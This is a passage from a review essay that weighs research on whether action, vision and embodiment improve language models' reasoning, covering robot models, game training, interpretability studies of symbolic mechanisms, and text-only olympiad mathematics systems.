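In another comparison, an agent that could move got every new combination of colour and shape right, while a network of nearly the same design that saw one still image per instruction got 80% right. This seems to favour action, but the agent also saw each object from many angles, which Hill and colleagues compare to data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the same pictures. Showing the second network a recording of everything the agent saw would separate the benefit of extra views from the benefit of choosing them.

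The agents also learned instructions such as "find something that is not a box". After practising "not" with six objects, an agent told to avoid an object outside that set succeeded 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Practice with 40 objects raised this to 60%, and with 100 objects to 78%. An agent can evidently learn something about negation by acting, but it needed a wide range of examples, and the study did not compare it with a learner given the same examples in text.

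In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, later published in *Science Robotics*, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2024) trained a network on verb-noun commands together with vision and proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Training on a wider variety of verb-noun combinations again improved performance on new ones. The researchers attribute this to how the network arranged its representations of language, which learning to move had helped shape. This is unusually direct evidence that action can change how a system represents words, though it comes from a small, purpose-built network.

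Few robots in such studies choose what to learn. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) uses robots that explore out of curiosity, and criticises earlier approaches for neglecting self-directed learning in infants.

### Household experience written down

*Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first attempts to give a language model simulated experience. The experience came from VirtualHome, a simulated household. A planning program searched for ways to achieve goals such as setting a table. It gained two points whenever it met part of the goal and lost 0.1 for every step. Other simulated people wandered at random and moved things, while software tracked every object. The language models were then trained on written versions of these events to write plans, name activities, count the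 objects in a place, and list the rooms an object had passed through.

All the tests used text alone. These are some of the scores for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following an object from room to room | 33.86 | 98.67 |
| Counting the objects in a place | 30.41 | 67.01 |
| Choosing an object relevant to a chore | 77.78 | 85.44 |
| Choosing an irrelevant object | 35.19 | 39.51 |
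| Saying which room an object was in before or after another | 30.00 | 34.50 |

The model improved most on tasks it had practised. On bAbI, an independent set of short puzzle stories, its score rose from 22.46 to 30.41 on questions that depend on three facts but fell from 40.48 to 26.08 on questions that depend on two. When the researchers trained a smaller model without object tracking, it scored 29.90 on tracking instead of 85.91. This was slightly below its score before any household training, so the other household tasks did not improve its tracking.

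The training method mattered as much as the experience. To limit forgetting, Xiang and colleagues changed only small matrices added to the model and penalised changes to important parameters:

L = L_tasks + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a parameter's original value, and Fᵢ estimates how much ordinary text prediction depends on it. With this protection, GPT-J's perplexity on general text rose only from 3.443 to 3.537. Without it, training on the same experience lowered the model's counting score to 16.49 and its score on relevant objects to 51.34.

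The study compares each model with its original version, but not with a version trained on an equal amount of other text. The language models were also never shown the house and never chose an action, and a simple program could have produced similar stories without simulating a room. The gains are therefore evidence that text alone, when it describes actions, can teach a model to keep track of objects.

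### What language gives a robot

In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) connected cameras and other sensors to Google's language model PaLM. PaLM-E writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the sponge", and a separate controller moves the robot. The model then receives a new image and can change its plan.

Prior training on text helped a model plan in scenes with more objects than it had trained on. In one experiment, the model received the positions of objects as numbers and trained on scenes with three to five objects. On scenes of that size, versions with and without prior training on text both planned about 96% of stacking tasks correctly. With eight objects, the version built on PaLM, a language model already trained on text, succeeded 89.3% of the time, while the version without that training succeeded 6.7% of the time. When the model had only 320 examples of a stacking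 task, adding general image-text data from the web and data from other robots raised its success rate from 32.9% to 74.6%.

Transfer in the other direction, from robots to language, is harder to find. Driess and colleagues compared PaLM with PaLM-E on 21 text-only tests, divided into understanding, mostly multiple-choice questions, and generation, where the model writes the answer:

| Size of the language model | Understanding | Generation |
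|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 64.7 → 55.0 | 32.4 → 4.1 |
| 62 billion | 72.3 → 69.2 | 47.8 → 18.4 |
| 540 billion | 78.2 → 78.5 | 53.8 → 51.7 |

Larger models forgot much less. But robot data made up only 8.9% of the training, and most of the rest was images with text, so the table cannot isolate the effect of training on action. One of the tests, PIQA, involves choosing which of two methods would achieve a physical goal, so training on robot data ought to help. The largest model gained 1.0 point on it but 2.5 points on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, so its gains were not specific to physical problems.

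### How robot training damages language

Training that concentrates on robot movements can cause much greater losses. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, compared the vision-language model PaliGemma with π0.5, a robot model built from it, and tried to combine the two. They split the difference between the models' parameters into components Δₖ and kept a fraction αₖ of each:

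θ_merged = θ_PaliGemma + Σ αₖ Δₖ

Setting every αₖ to 0 gives back PaliGemma, and setting every one to 1 gives the robot model. The researchers adjusted the fractions to preserve both skills:

| Model | Questions about photographs | Spatial questions about robot scenes | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 21.7% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 0% | 91% |
| Merged | 48.7% | 17.3% | 90% |

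The fractions had to be chosen separately, since a plain average of PaliGemma and a similar robot model, π0-FAST, completed no robot tasks. Merging partly restores PaliGemma's own parameters, so the merged model's recovery does not show that π0.5 had kept its language skills. The merged model did no better than PaliGemma on spatial questions about robot scenes, where training on action was most likely to help.

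A model that scores near zero has often stopped giving usable answers. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), robot training lowered Qwen3-VL's score on POPE from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture, so guessing would score far higher. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that π0, an earlier model in the same family as π0.5, tended to answer by repeating the fragment "increa". A test that requires answers in words can't detect anything such a model has learned about the world from moving a robot.

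Researchers disagree about how to prevent the damage. Training on equal parts robot data and questions about pictures did not prevent it in *TwinBrainVLA*. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a model trained on both kinds of data kept most of its abilities, although its scores fell from 47.3% to 41.0% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical situations, and from 92.6% to 87.6% on questions about 3D space. *Actions as Language* (2025) attributes the damage to the mismatch between robot data and the text and images the model originally learned from. It describes movements in ordinary words, so training needs to change the model only slightly, and reports that the model's core abilities survive.

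*LangForce* (2026) proposes a different cause: a robot model can often choose its movements without relying much on the instruction, which leaves its representations of language unused. Its method rewards movements that depend on the instruction. The resulting model could still converse and completed 66.5% of a set of simulated tasks, compared with 55.2% for the standard version.

Robot training can even harm a model's spatial understanding. *MAPS* (2025) describes a study in which a vision encoder lost much of its information about depth during such training. Training on robot movements also doesn't always prepare a model to control a robot better than training on language does. In *RoboAlign* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on language data and another on robot movements, froze both, and attached a new part to each to control a robot. In an unfamiliar simulated environment,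 the copy trained on language completed an average of 2.32 tasks in a row out of five, compared with 1.26 for the copy trained on movements. On a second benchmark, the copy trained on movements scored slightly higher, 81.5% against 79.6%.

These losses are weak evidence against grounded cognition because many of these models received no other training while learning movements, whereas a child who is learning to grasp a cup keeps hearing and using language.

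### Games and mathematics

Training on games does less damage, and some researchers hope it improves reasoning in general. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the arcade game Snake. The model was given a 10-by-10 board with two snakes, had to name the best and worst next moves, and was rewarded if it was right. The positions came from games in which another program controlled the snakes, so the model apparently did not have to play on from the moves it chose.

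They then tested the model on questions with pictures. The average covers mathematics, geometry and scenes of coloured shapes:

| Training on Snake | Average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 47.7 |
| Picture and written description | 62.3 | 49.4 |
| Written description only | 59.6 | 48.5 |
| Picture and description, without hints about how to reason | 59.5 | 48.0 |
| Picture and description, with random moves marked as right | 49.4 | 47.5 |

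The last row shows that the model had to learn good moves to benefit. But most of the improvement did not depend on seeing the board, since a written description alone produced 10.5 of the 13.2 points. The effect on mathematics was small and may have come more from the hints than from the game. The hints included advice such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, and without them mathematics improved by only 0.3 points.

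Adding a second game, about rotated objects, brought the mathematics score to 50.6, compared with 50.1 for a model that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems. This suggests that practice at reasoning carries over between subjects, whether or not the practice involves action. *GlyphBench* (2026) more systematically compares a model trained on games with one trained on mathematics and one trained on code.

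### Learning the results of actions from video

A model might learn what actions do mostly by watching. Tong and colleagues tested this with recordings from robots moving around outdoors and indoors. The model received four views from a robot's camera and a movement written as numbers, and had to predict the next view. To plan a route, the researchers sampled sequences of eight movements, used the model to predict where each would lead, and favoured those whose predicted final view looked most like a picture of the goal.

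A model trained on 50 billion tokens each of navigation data and ordinary video planned more accurately than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Captioned images and text also helped, but less than video. In a second experiment, which fixed total training at 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above about 1% did not noticeably improve performance. The model could also respond to commands unlike any in its navigation data, such as "get out of the shadow!", though the paper shows this only in examples.

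Ordinary video includes many shots from moving cameras, so the model could learn from it how a view changes as the camera turns. It may have needed the navigation data mainly to connect commands with those changes. Still, the navigation data made up 1% of 200 billion tokens, and 2 billion tokens is a lot of experience. Navigation is also easy to learn by watching, because the camera's movement causes most of the change in the view. Video would help less with the lamp and the heater, where the obvious pattern is misleading.

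### How much of the embodied claim researchers have tested

To show that action improves thinking in words, a study needs a comparison model that differs only in lacking the action, and a test that contains only text. The main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Matched text-only model | Text-only test |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | No | No |
| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues | No | No |
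| Xiang and colleagues | Only the original model, without equal extra training | Yes |
| Driess and colleagues | Only the original model, and over 90% of the added data was not from robots | Yes |
| Aissi and colleagues | No, the original model already had vision | No |
| *LangForce* | No, the original model already had vision | Examples of conversation only |
| *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* | No, it compares π0 with unrelated models | Yes, PIQA |
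| Xie and colleagues | No, though one version trained on a written game | No |
| Tong and colleagues | Yes, but the other model also received captions and plain video | Perplexity only |

None of these studies meets both conditions, so the claim that acting improves a language model's thinking remains almost entirely untested.

A variant of the experiment that replaced pictures with blanks could test what watching and acting each add to training on text. Three models would train on the same text. The first would also act in a simulated world, the second would receive a recording of what the first saw, and the third would receive blanks. All three would then answer written questions about causes and physical arrangements. If the first model did better than the second, the difference would show what acting adds to watching, and if the second did better than the third, that difference would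 show what watching adds to text.

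## Symbols and abstract reasoning inside models

Training on images or actions could give a model more information about the world or a better way to combine what it already knows. Theories that treat thought as a separate module explain this combining with symbols, while Barsalou explains it with simulations. Researchers can now look for symbols inside models and check whether the models needed perception to develop them.

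### An operational test for symbols

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "lamp river lamp" and "spoon cloud spoon", followed by "brick apple". The next word should be "brick", because the lines follow the pattern A-B-A. If the earlier lines were "lamp river river" and "spoon cloud cloud", the pattern would be A-B-B and the answer "apple". The words are arbitrary, so knowing what they mean or which ones usually occur together doesn't help. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

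A model could solve such problems with a symbolic representation, an internal code for a role such as A. A code of this kind should pass three tests:

- It stays the same when the filler changes, so the code for A is the same for "lamp" and "spoon".
- Rules can combine it with other codes, as when the same two roles form both A-B-A and A-B-B.
- Editing it changes the model's answer in the way the rule predicts.

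Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, turned the last test into a measurement. Their prompts contain one complete example and one unfinished one. They average the hidden state of the example's third word over many A-B-A prompts to get e_A, and over A-B-B prompts made from the same words to get e_B. They then take a new A-B-A prompt and replace the hidden state z of its third word with

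z − e_A + e_B

Suppose role A contributes (2, 0) to a hidden state, role B contributes (0, 2), and "lamp" contributes (1, 5). The hidden state for "lamp" in role A is then (3, 5). Subtracting the role A average from the role B average cancels the words' contributions and leaves (−2, 2). The edit adds this difference to the hidden state and gives (1, 7), which is the hidden state for "lamp" in role B. If the model relies on the role code, it should now complete the unfinished example as A-B-B, although the prompt still shows A-B-A. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which this happens.

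The measured code might stand for the whole pattern rather than the third word's role, because the third word has role A only in A-B-A and role B only in A-B-B. Such a code would still be abstract, but a model might not be able to reuse it in other rules.

### How text-only models follow a pattern

In Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the text-only model Llama 3 70B completed 95% of these patterns correctly after two examples. Each layer of the model contains many attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism. The researchers found three kinds that work in sequence:

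1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within an example. In "lamp river lamp", they connect the third word to the first and pass on mainly where the match is, not which word matched.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles that ended the earlier examples to predict the role that should come next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, which gives "brick".

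To check that the heads really do this, the researchers transplanted activations between prompts. "Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" end with the same word, but it has role A in one and role B in the other. Moving a head's output from one prompt to the other at that word therefore changes the role and leaves the word alone. They scored the effect as

s = (f*[y*] − f*[y]) − (f[y*] − f[y])

Here y is the original answer, y* is the answer under the other rule, and f and f* are the model's scores for a word before and after the transplant. If "brick" (y) scores 9 and "apple" (y*) scores 5 before the transplant, and they score 7 and 8 after it, then s is 1 − (−4), or 5.

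When the researchers disabled the heads with the highest scores, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost every head was disabled. The symbolic induction heads had little in common with ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13), which find an earlier copy of a word and repeat what followed it.

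These codes are only approximately symbolic. The outputs of the first two kinds of head mostly grouped prompts by role but kept some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

Llama 3 learned from human writing, but Li and Webb trained small models from scratch on arbitrary tokens that a program had arranged into patterns. These models had no images and no language. They developed symbol abstraction heads too, although they applied the rule in a different way from Llama 3. The flip rate depended on how varied the training data were:

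| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Number of different tokens | 5% (100 tokens) | Close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | Near 0% (all of them) | 98% (none of them) |

With 100 tokens and two rules, the models answered new problems correctly even though the flip rate was only 5%, so correct answers do not show that a model uses symbols. Much longer training raised the flip rate in these models too. Network design mattered less. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network without attention, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs.

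This result is the cleanest evidence against the claim that abstraction requires perception, because the training data contained neither perception nor human thought about the world. But the rules were very simple, and following a pattern like A-B-A is far from understanding justice or proving a theorem.

### Places as symbols

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a model has to bind each colour to the right shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B does this. They gave it a picture of several coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining shape. Attention heads in layers 18 to 21 computed the position of that shape, and heads in layers 21 to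 27 then used the position to retrieve its colour and shape.

The researchers call the code for a place a position ID. They calculated the average difference between the codes for two places and used it to swap the codes of two objects without swapping their colours. When they then asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the other shape's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The same average difference worked whatever objects were in the two places, so position IDs pass the tests of staying constant across objects and of changing the answer when swapped.

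Faulty codes also explain some of the model's mistakes. With 16 objects in a grid, accuracy was 79% when the objects were distinctive but 59% when many shared a colour or shape. The position codes were also weaker when many objects shared these features. Replacing the weak codes with average codes from pictures of distinctive objects raised accuracy to 70%.

Position IDs are both symbol-like and spatial. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the information these models use for spatial binding comes from the vision encoder, and a smaller part comes from the language model. This fits Barsalou's account of "above", in which two regions of space can hold any two objects. It also supports his view that a perceptual system can perform symbolic functions, at least when the model is given an image.

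Binding does not require vision, though. Assouel and colleagues note that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had already found similar codes, called binding IDs, in language models that read text. Li and Webb's small models also developed them when they learned to match names with attributes, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall", where the correct answer to a question about Bob is "tall". The study of position IDs did not compare Qwen2-VL with a text-only counterpart, so it cannot show whether visual training changed how the model handles text.

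### A mechanism that appeared after visual training

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to a symbolic mechanism that only visual training produced. They trained a small model on written lists such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by "the circle is item A, the triangle is item B" and a question about which item is red. The model was always right with up to eight objects, the most it had seen in training, but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer lists. It had learned a shortcut, matching "red" to "circle" because both were in the first pair, without connecting the colour to the shape.

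The researchers went on training the model with pictures in place of the written lists, and then with a mixture of 80% text and 20% pictures. The lists still had at most eight objects. A picture breaks up into many more vectors than a short list has words, so they also trained versions with meaningless filler between the pairs, to see whether practice with longer sequences was enough. These are the results on written lists that were longer than any in training:

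| Training | Accuracy | How the model mainly linked items |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% | By place in the list |
| Text with filler | 57.5% | By place in the list |
| Text, then pictures | 69.5% | By content |
| Text, then pictures, with filler | 83.6% | By content |

After training on pictures, the model linked "red" to "circle" and carried that information forward wherever the pair appeared in the list. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that pictures made the shortcut useless because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. This is good evidence that visual training can change how a model processes text.

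The paper is weaker evidence about symbols. It calls linking by content "symbolic", but a code that depends on the word "red" changes when its filler changes. The list position that the text-only model tracked is closer to a code that stays the same across fillers, and closer to a position ID. Pictures may also not be the only way to prevent the shortcut. Written descriptions with varied sentences would make list position less useful too, and Li and Webb's results suggest that varied tokens can be enough to produce role codes.

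Larger models show a difference of degree. In three generations of Qwen, the researchers measured how strongly each model linked items by content relative to place:

| Generation | Text-only | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

Every ratio is above 1, so even the text-only models relied more on content. The vision-language models were also better at finding facts in long written lists. On one such task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. But the models in each pair differ in more than visual training, and extra training on long documents could produce the same gain. No matched pair has yet shown a role code that depends on visual training.

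### Linking words to their surroundings

A role code can work without referring to anything. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a model comes to connect a word with what is around the speaker. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes such as "takes book from mother". They gave each word two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so at the start of training the "book" in a note had no more connection to the spoken "book" than to any other word.

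They measured the connection by comparing how well the model predicts a spoken word after a matching note and after a mismatched one:

G = average of log [p(spoken "book" | "book" in the note) / p(spoken "book" | "toy" in the note)]

If the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02, this is log 5, or about 1.61. Across 100 nouns, G grew during training in Transformers, the usual kind of language model, and in Mamba-2, a newer design. Early in training, words whose two tokens often occurred near each other had the largest gains. This relationship later weakened while G kept rising, so the models had learned more than which tokens occur near each other.

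The links formed mainly in layers 7 to 9 of a 12-layer Transformer. There, aggregate heads carried information from the word in the note to the point where the model was about to predict the spoken word. Other heads, called gather heads, collected context around the word in the note. The researchers disabled each kind and measured surprisal, which is the loss on the correct word:

| Heads disabled | Surprisal | Same number of random heads disabled |
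|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | n/a |
| Gather heads | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |

The model therefore depended on the aggregate heads but not on the gather heads.

LSTMs, an older kind of network, barely learned the links. They read one token at a time, compress everything so far into a fixed-size memory, and can't look up an earlier item by its content. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result to both the compression and the lack of lookup. Compression alone can't be the reason, since Mamba-2 also has a fixed-size memory. The multilayer perceptron that learned A-B-A did not face this difficulty because it received the whole sequence at once.

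In this version of the experiment, the surroundings were written words. The model learned to connect one set of arbitrary tokens with another, as a learner with only a dictionary might. The researchers accept that this can count as symbol binding. In a second version, they replaced the words with photographs encoded by DINOv2, which had learned without text. The links formed again, though the effect was smaller. Disabling aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while disabling random heads raised it to 8.11.

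The photographs bring the experiment closer to Harnad's idea of a name attached to a visual detector. The causal tests still cover only the path from an image's vectors to a word inside the model, and using images does not settle the philosophical question of whether those vectors are about books. The two versions of the experiment suggest that a model can use the same kind of mechanism to connect words with written descriptions and with images.

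### Practice with meaningless symbols

If perception supplied something essential to abstract reasoning, practice with symbols that stand for nothing should not help much. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, found that it can. Before training small language models on text, they trained them on a stack, a list in which "push" adds an item to the top and "pop" removes the top item. For example:

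push A, push B, pop, push C

This leaves A and C. The model had to predict the final contents, so it had to keep track of every change.

Practice with the stack added only about 1% to the number of training tokens. The models then trained on web text and finally on questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched the correct ones. The practice raised scores on the MuSiQue question set by up to 3.9 points, although it did not make the models better at predicting text. The benefit was consistent for questions in which each step depends on the one before, but not for questions that compare separate facts.

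Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the benefit of stack practice, for two reasons. First, models that practised with queues did worse on the questions than models with no practice. In a queue, "pop" removes the oldest item, so the same instructions leave B and C. Second, stack practice helped less in the middle of training on text, and did not help afterwards. The advantage of early practice remained after billions of tokens of text.

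The models were small, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, and showed the benefit only after fine-tuning on the questions. Larger models might learn the same skill from text anyway. But the models tested never saw an image, so these results show abstract practice improving later reasoning without any visual training.

The results of Shinnick and colleagues also suggest another explanation for some gains from images. A tower of blocks is a stack, so the Blocksworld gain from training on pictures might come from practice with that structure. The queue failed, which suggests that only the right structure would help. Shinnick and colleagues did not test Blocksworld, but researchers could test this explanation there by comparing training on pictures with training on stacks.

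### Contest mathematics without pictures

Mathematics is a much harder test of abstract reasoning. Most leading models also train on images, so the strongest systems are not the best evidence of what text alone makes possible. Gemini Deep Think, for instance, reached the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2025, but Gemini models accept pictures. Checking a proof with software would settle whether the reasoning is correct, but not whether the model could have produced it without training on images.

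A cleaner case is the system that Moshkov, Ge and colleagues entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). It was built from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model NVIDIA had pretrained on 20 trillion tokens of text. The system received the problems as typed text and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without internet access, a calculator or proof-checking software. It wrote hundreds of attempts at each problem, criticised them and revised the best. Official graders gave it 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for gold. It solved four problems completely and earned one point on each of the other two.

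Images could have influenced even this system indirectly. One of its three versions of Nemotron learned from proofs written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which may have trained on images. This is worth checking because *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a related model that trained on images from the start.

Earlier evidence comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model from the text-only DeepSeek-V3 family. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest in which the best human score was 90. On a separate set of 91 problems, it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, including geometry, where diagrams might seem most useful. That comparison is less reliable, because the team's own model graded the proofs and the other two models had not been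 specialised for writing them.

The training shows how a model can learn to recognise a valid argument without checking it against a scene. Mathematicians first graded proofs, and a second model learned to predict their grades. The model that writes proofs then received the reward

R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own assessment)

provided that it followed the required format. A wrong proof earns nothing if the model calls it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model admits the errors. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Barsalou traces the everyday concept of truth to comparing a thought with the world. In mathematics, comparing one piece of text with others seems to be enough for a high level of skill, though not for perfect judgement. Nemotron's own checks gave too much credit to its attempts at the two IMO problems it failed to solve.

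### The replies and how to test them

A defender of grounded cognition can again reply that people with bodies wrote the training text. A mathematician might have pictured a curve and then written an argument that never mentions the picture. Contest results therefore show that a learner can acquire mathematical skill without perception of its own, but not that anyone could have invented mathematics without perception. The reply does not apply to A-B-A patterns or stacks, because a program generated those sequences, and they contain no one's thoughts about the world.

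Mathematical notation is spatial. Exponents sit above the line, fractions have a top and a bottom, and matrices have rows and columns. A defender of grounded cognition can also cite this layout, which fits Barsalou's account of formal logic, but Nemotron received the notation as LaTeX, a typed code in which a fraction is a command followed by its two parts. If the order of symbols in a line counted as spatial too, almost any sequence would count as perceptual, and the claim that reasoning depends on perception would rule out very little.

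Some experiments could distinguish between the two views. To test the reply about human authors, researchers could train a model only on formal material generated by programs, with no human proofs, and then give it new kinds of abstract problems. Success would show that such reasoning does not need embodied thought, even indirectly, through human writing. Failure would be harder to interpret, unless adding pictures or actions to the training data fixed the problem and adding an equal amount of meaningless but structured data did not.

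Researchers could test whether the layout of notation helps models learn by rewriting the same proofs in an arbitrary code that keeps the logic but removes every useful feature of the layout. If it does, a model trained on the rewritten proofs should learn less than one trained on the originals.

A third experiment could add a test for symbols to the proposed comparison of matched pictures, mismatched pictures, artificial patterns and blanks. Researchers would measure the flip rate for roles in written rules that none of the models had seen. If only the model with matched pictures developed codes that worked in the new rules, perception would contribute something to abstract reasoning that practice with structure does not.
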